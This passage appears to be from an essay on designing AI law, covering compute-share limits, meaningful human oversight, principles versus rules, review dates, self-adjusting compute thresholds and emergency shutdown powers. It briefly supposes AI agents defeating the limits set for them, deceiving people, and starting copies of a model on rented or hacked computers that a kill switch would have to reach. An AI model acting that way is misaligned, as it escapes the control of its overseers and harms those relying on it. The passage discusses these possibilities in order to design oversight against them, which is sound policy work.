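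A limit on the share of compute used for research is the closest of these to a low-expertise tool, but this new proxy can easily miss its purpose. If the limit is 40 per cent, a company with one million chips may use 400,000 of them for research. If it buys another million, it may use 800,000, doubling its research compute without breaking the rule. An absolute limit would avoid this but would need frequent revision. Under either rule, inspectors would have to tell research apart from other work, even though the same chip can process customers' requests in the morning and run an experiment in the afternoon.

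Human oversight is just as hard to turn into a number. Officials could easily check whether a company follows a rule that a person must approve every change an AI makes to its training software. But if agents proposed 10,000 changes in an eight-hour day, one engineer would have less than three seconds for each. The SAFE AI Act uses the word "meaningful" to exclude this sort of approval, which leaves officials to judge what qualifies.

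### Broad wording and who interprets it

Laws can prepare for unknown risks by defining risk broadly. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes any reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that comes from a model's advanced capabilities and can spread widely. This definition could cover automated AI research without an amendment. California's definition of catastrophic risk is a closed list with numerical thresholds, which is easier to apply, but adding a new risk would require a new law.

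*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares principles and rules as ways to regulate frontier AI. A principle might require that AI systems be safe and secure, while a rule might require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which precautions work best. The paper recommends starting with principles, closely supervising how developers apply them, and writing more specific rules as knowledge improves.

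The EU has done something like this. The AI Act states the duties broadly, and the Code of Practice supplies the details, including four risks that developers of the most capable models must always consider: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also look for other risks. The EU can revise the Code without amending the Act, but writing it took from September 2024 to July 2025 and involved about a thousand participants.

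One objection to broad wording is that somebody has to decide what it means, which requires the expertise the government lacks. The US Congress in effect left prosecutors and judges to decide what counted as a crime when it prohibited gaining access to a computer "without authorization" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Winter and Bullock explain that, read literally, the law makes it a crime to share a password with a partner or to check social media at work against company rules. Prosecutors charged several people for breaking a website's terms of service or workplace rules before courts narrowed the law.

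Antitrust law is a more encouraging example. The Sherman Act of 1890 simply bans agreements in restraint of trade, and it still works after more than a century of new industries. But it relies on specialist lawyers, economists and a large body of court decisions, none of which exists for frontier AI.

Principles demand the most judgment in the early years, when a state has the least experience. That objection is right, and Schuett and colleagues largely accept it, since they want governments to build up regulatory capacity urgently. Broad wording does let a state decide real cases instead of predicting them, but it is safer for some duties than for others. If a law tells developers to report any action by which an agent defeats the limits set for it, an unclear case means only that somebody writes a short report. The legislature has more reason to be specific when it punishes developers for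 creating an "unreasonable risk", because a developer could lose a product and spend years in litigation over an unclear case.

Winter and Bullock suggest the more modest remedy of stating a rule's purpose in the rule itself and instructing courts to interpret it accordingly. This could help a judge decide whether an agent's deception was serious enough to report under SB 53, but it would not let the judge read a threshold of 10²⁶ as 10²⁵. There is also little evidence on how well such clauses work.

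Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, thinks governments focus too much on what the rules should say and too little on the institutions that produce them. Her examples include registers of frontier models and of autonomous agents. If agents had to carry a registered identity, a company attacked by one could find out whose it was without waiting for the developer to notice. Officials need little technical knowledge to keep a register, and a sudden change in what developers register could be the first sign that a law no longer fits the technology.

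### Review dates and emergency orders

A legislature can also require a review of the law by a set date. Winter and Bullock support such reviews but warn that agencies often treat them as a formality. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* adds that replacing each failed test with a better one is not enough, because people will learn to beat the new one too. Oversight bodies need a way to detect when their measures are failing. For a compute threshold, the state could pay each year to test five models just below the line and five just above it. If the two groups performed equally well, the threshold would no longer separate more capable models from less capable ones.

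What happens if nobody acts on the review is at least as important. Under SB 53, the old definitions simply continue. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, forces a decision but could leave the state with no rule at all if legislators disagree. A third possibility is a threshold that changes by itself. Suppose California's fell threefold each year unless an agency stopped it:

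T(t) = 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ

After two years the threshold would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If efficiency had improved sixfold each year, that would be four times too high, while a fixed threshold would be 36 times too high. Adjusting at the wrong rate would still do less damage than not adjusting at all, as long as the agency watched for the threshold covering too many harmless models. Adjustment only corrects for drift in a known proxy, training compute, and would not address a danger that has little to do with it.

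Emergency powers are better suited to dangers that nobody has described. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue halting orders almost as soon as it passed, long before its other measures began. AB 1 would let Cal OES order a developer to contain an incident or disclose information about it. According to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026), California's proposed shutdown power would apply when a company refused to act. The executive branch can move quickly without these powers. In early December a White House task force on superintelligence gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

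An official can order a company to stop a model with very little technical knowledge, but needs a great deal to use that power well. Stopping a harmless model could interrupt the work of hospitals and companies that depend on it, while an official who waits for proof of danger may act too late. An order to disclose information is a safer first step, because a mistake does much less harm and the answer helps the official decide whether to go further. The legislature can also require the government to give written reasons for an order to stop a model and renew it every few days. The Commerce Department did not have to do either when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June.

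A shutdown order also works only if the developer can carry it out. In his order, Newsom therefore asked whether independent verifiers could continually test each kill switch. They would have to check that it stops every copy of the model, including copies that agents have started on rented or hacked computers. If the developer has already published the model's weights, an order to the company can't stop people who downloaded them from running the model.
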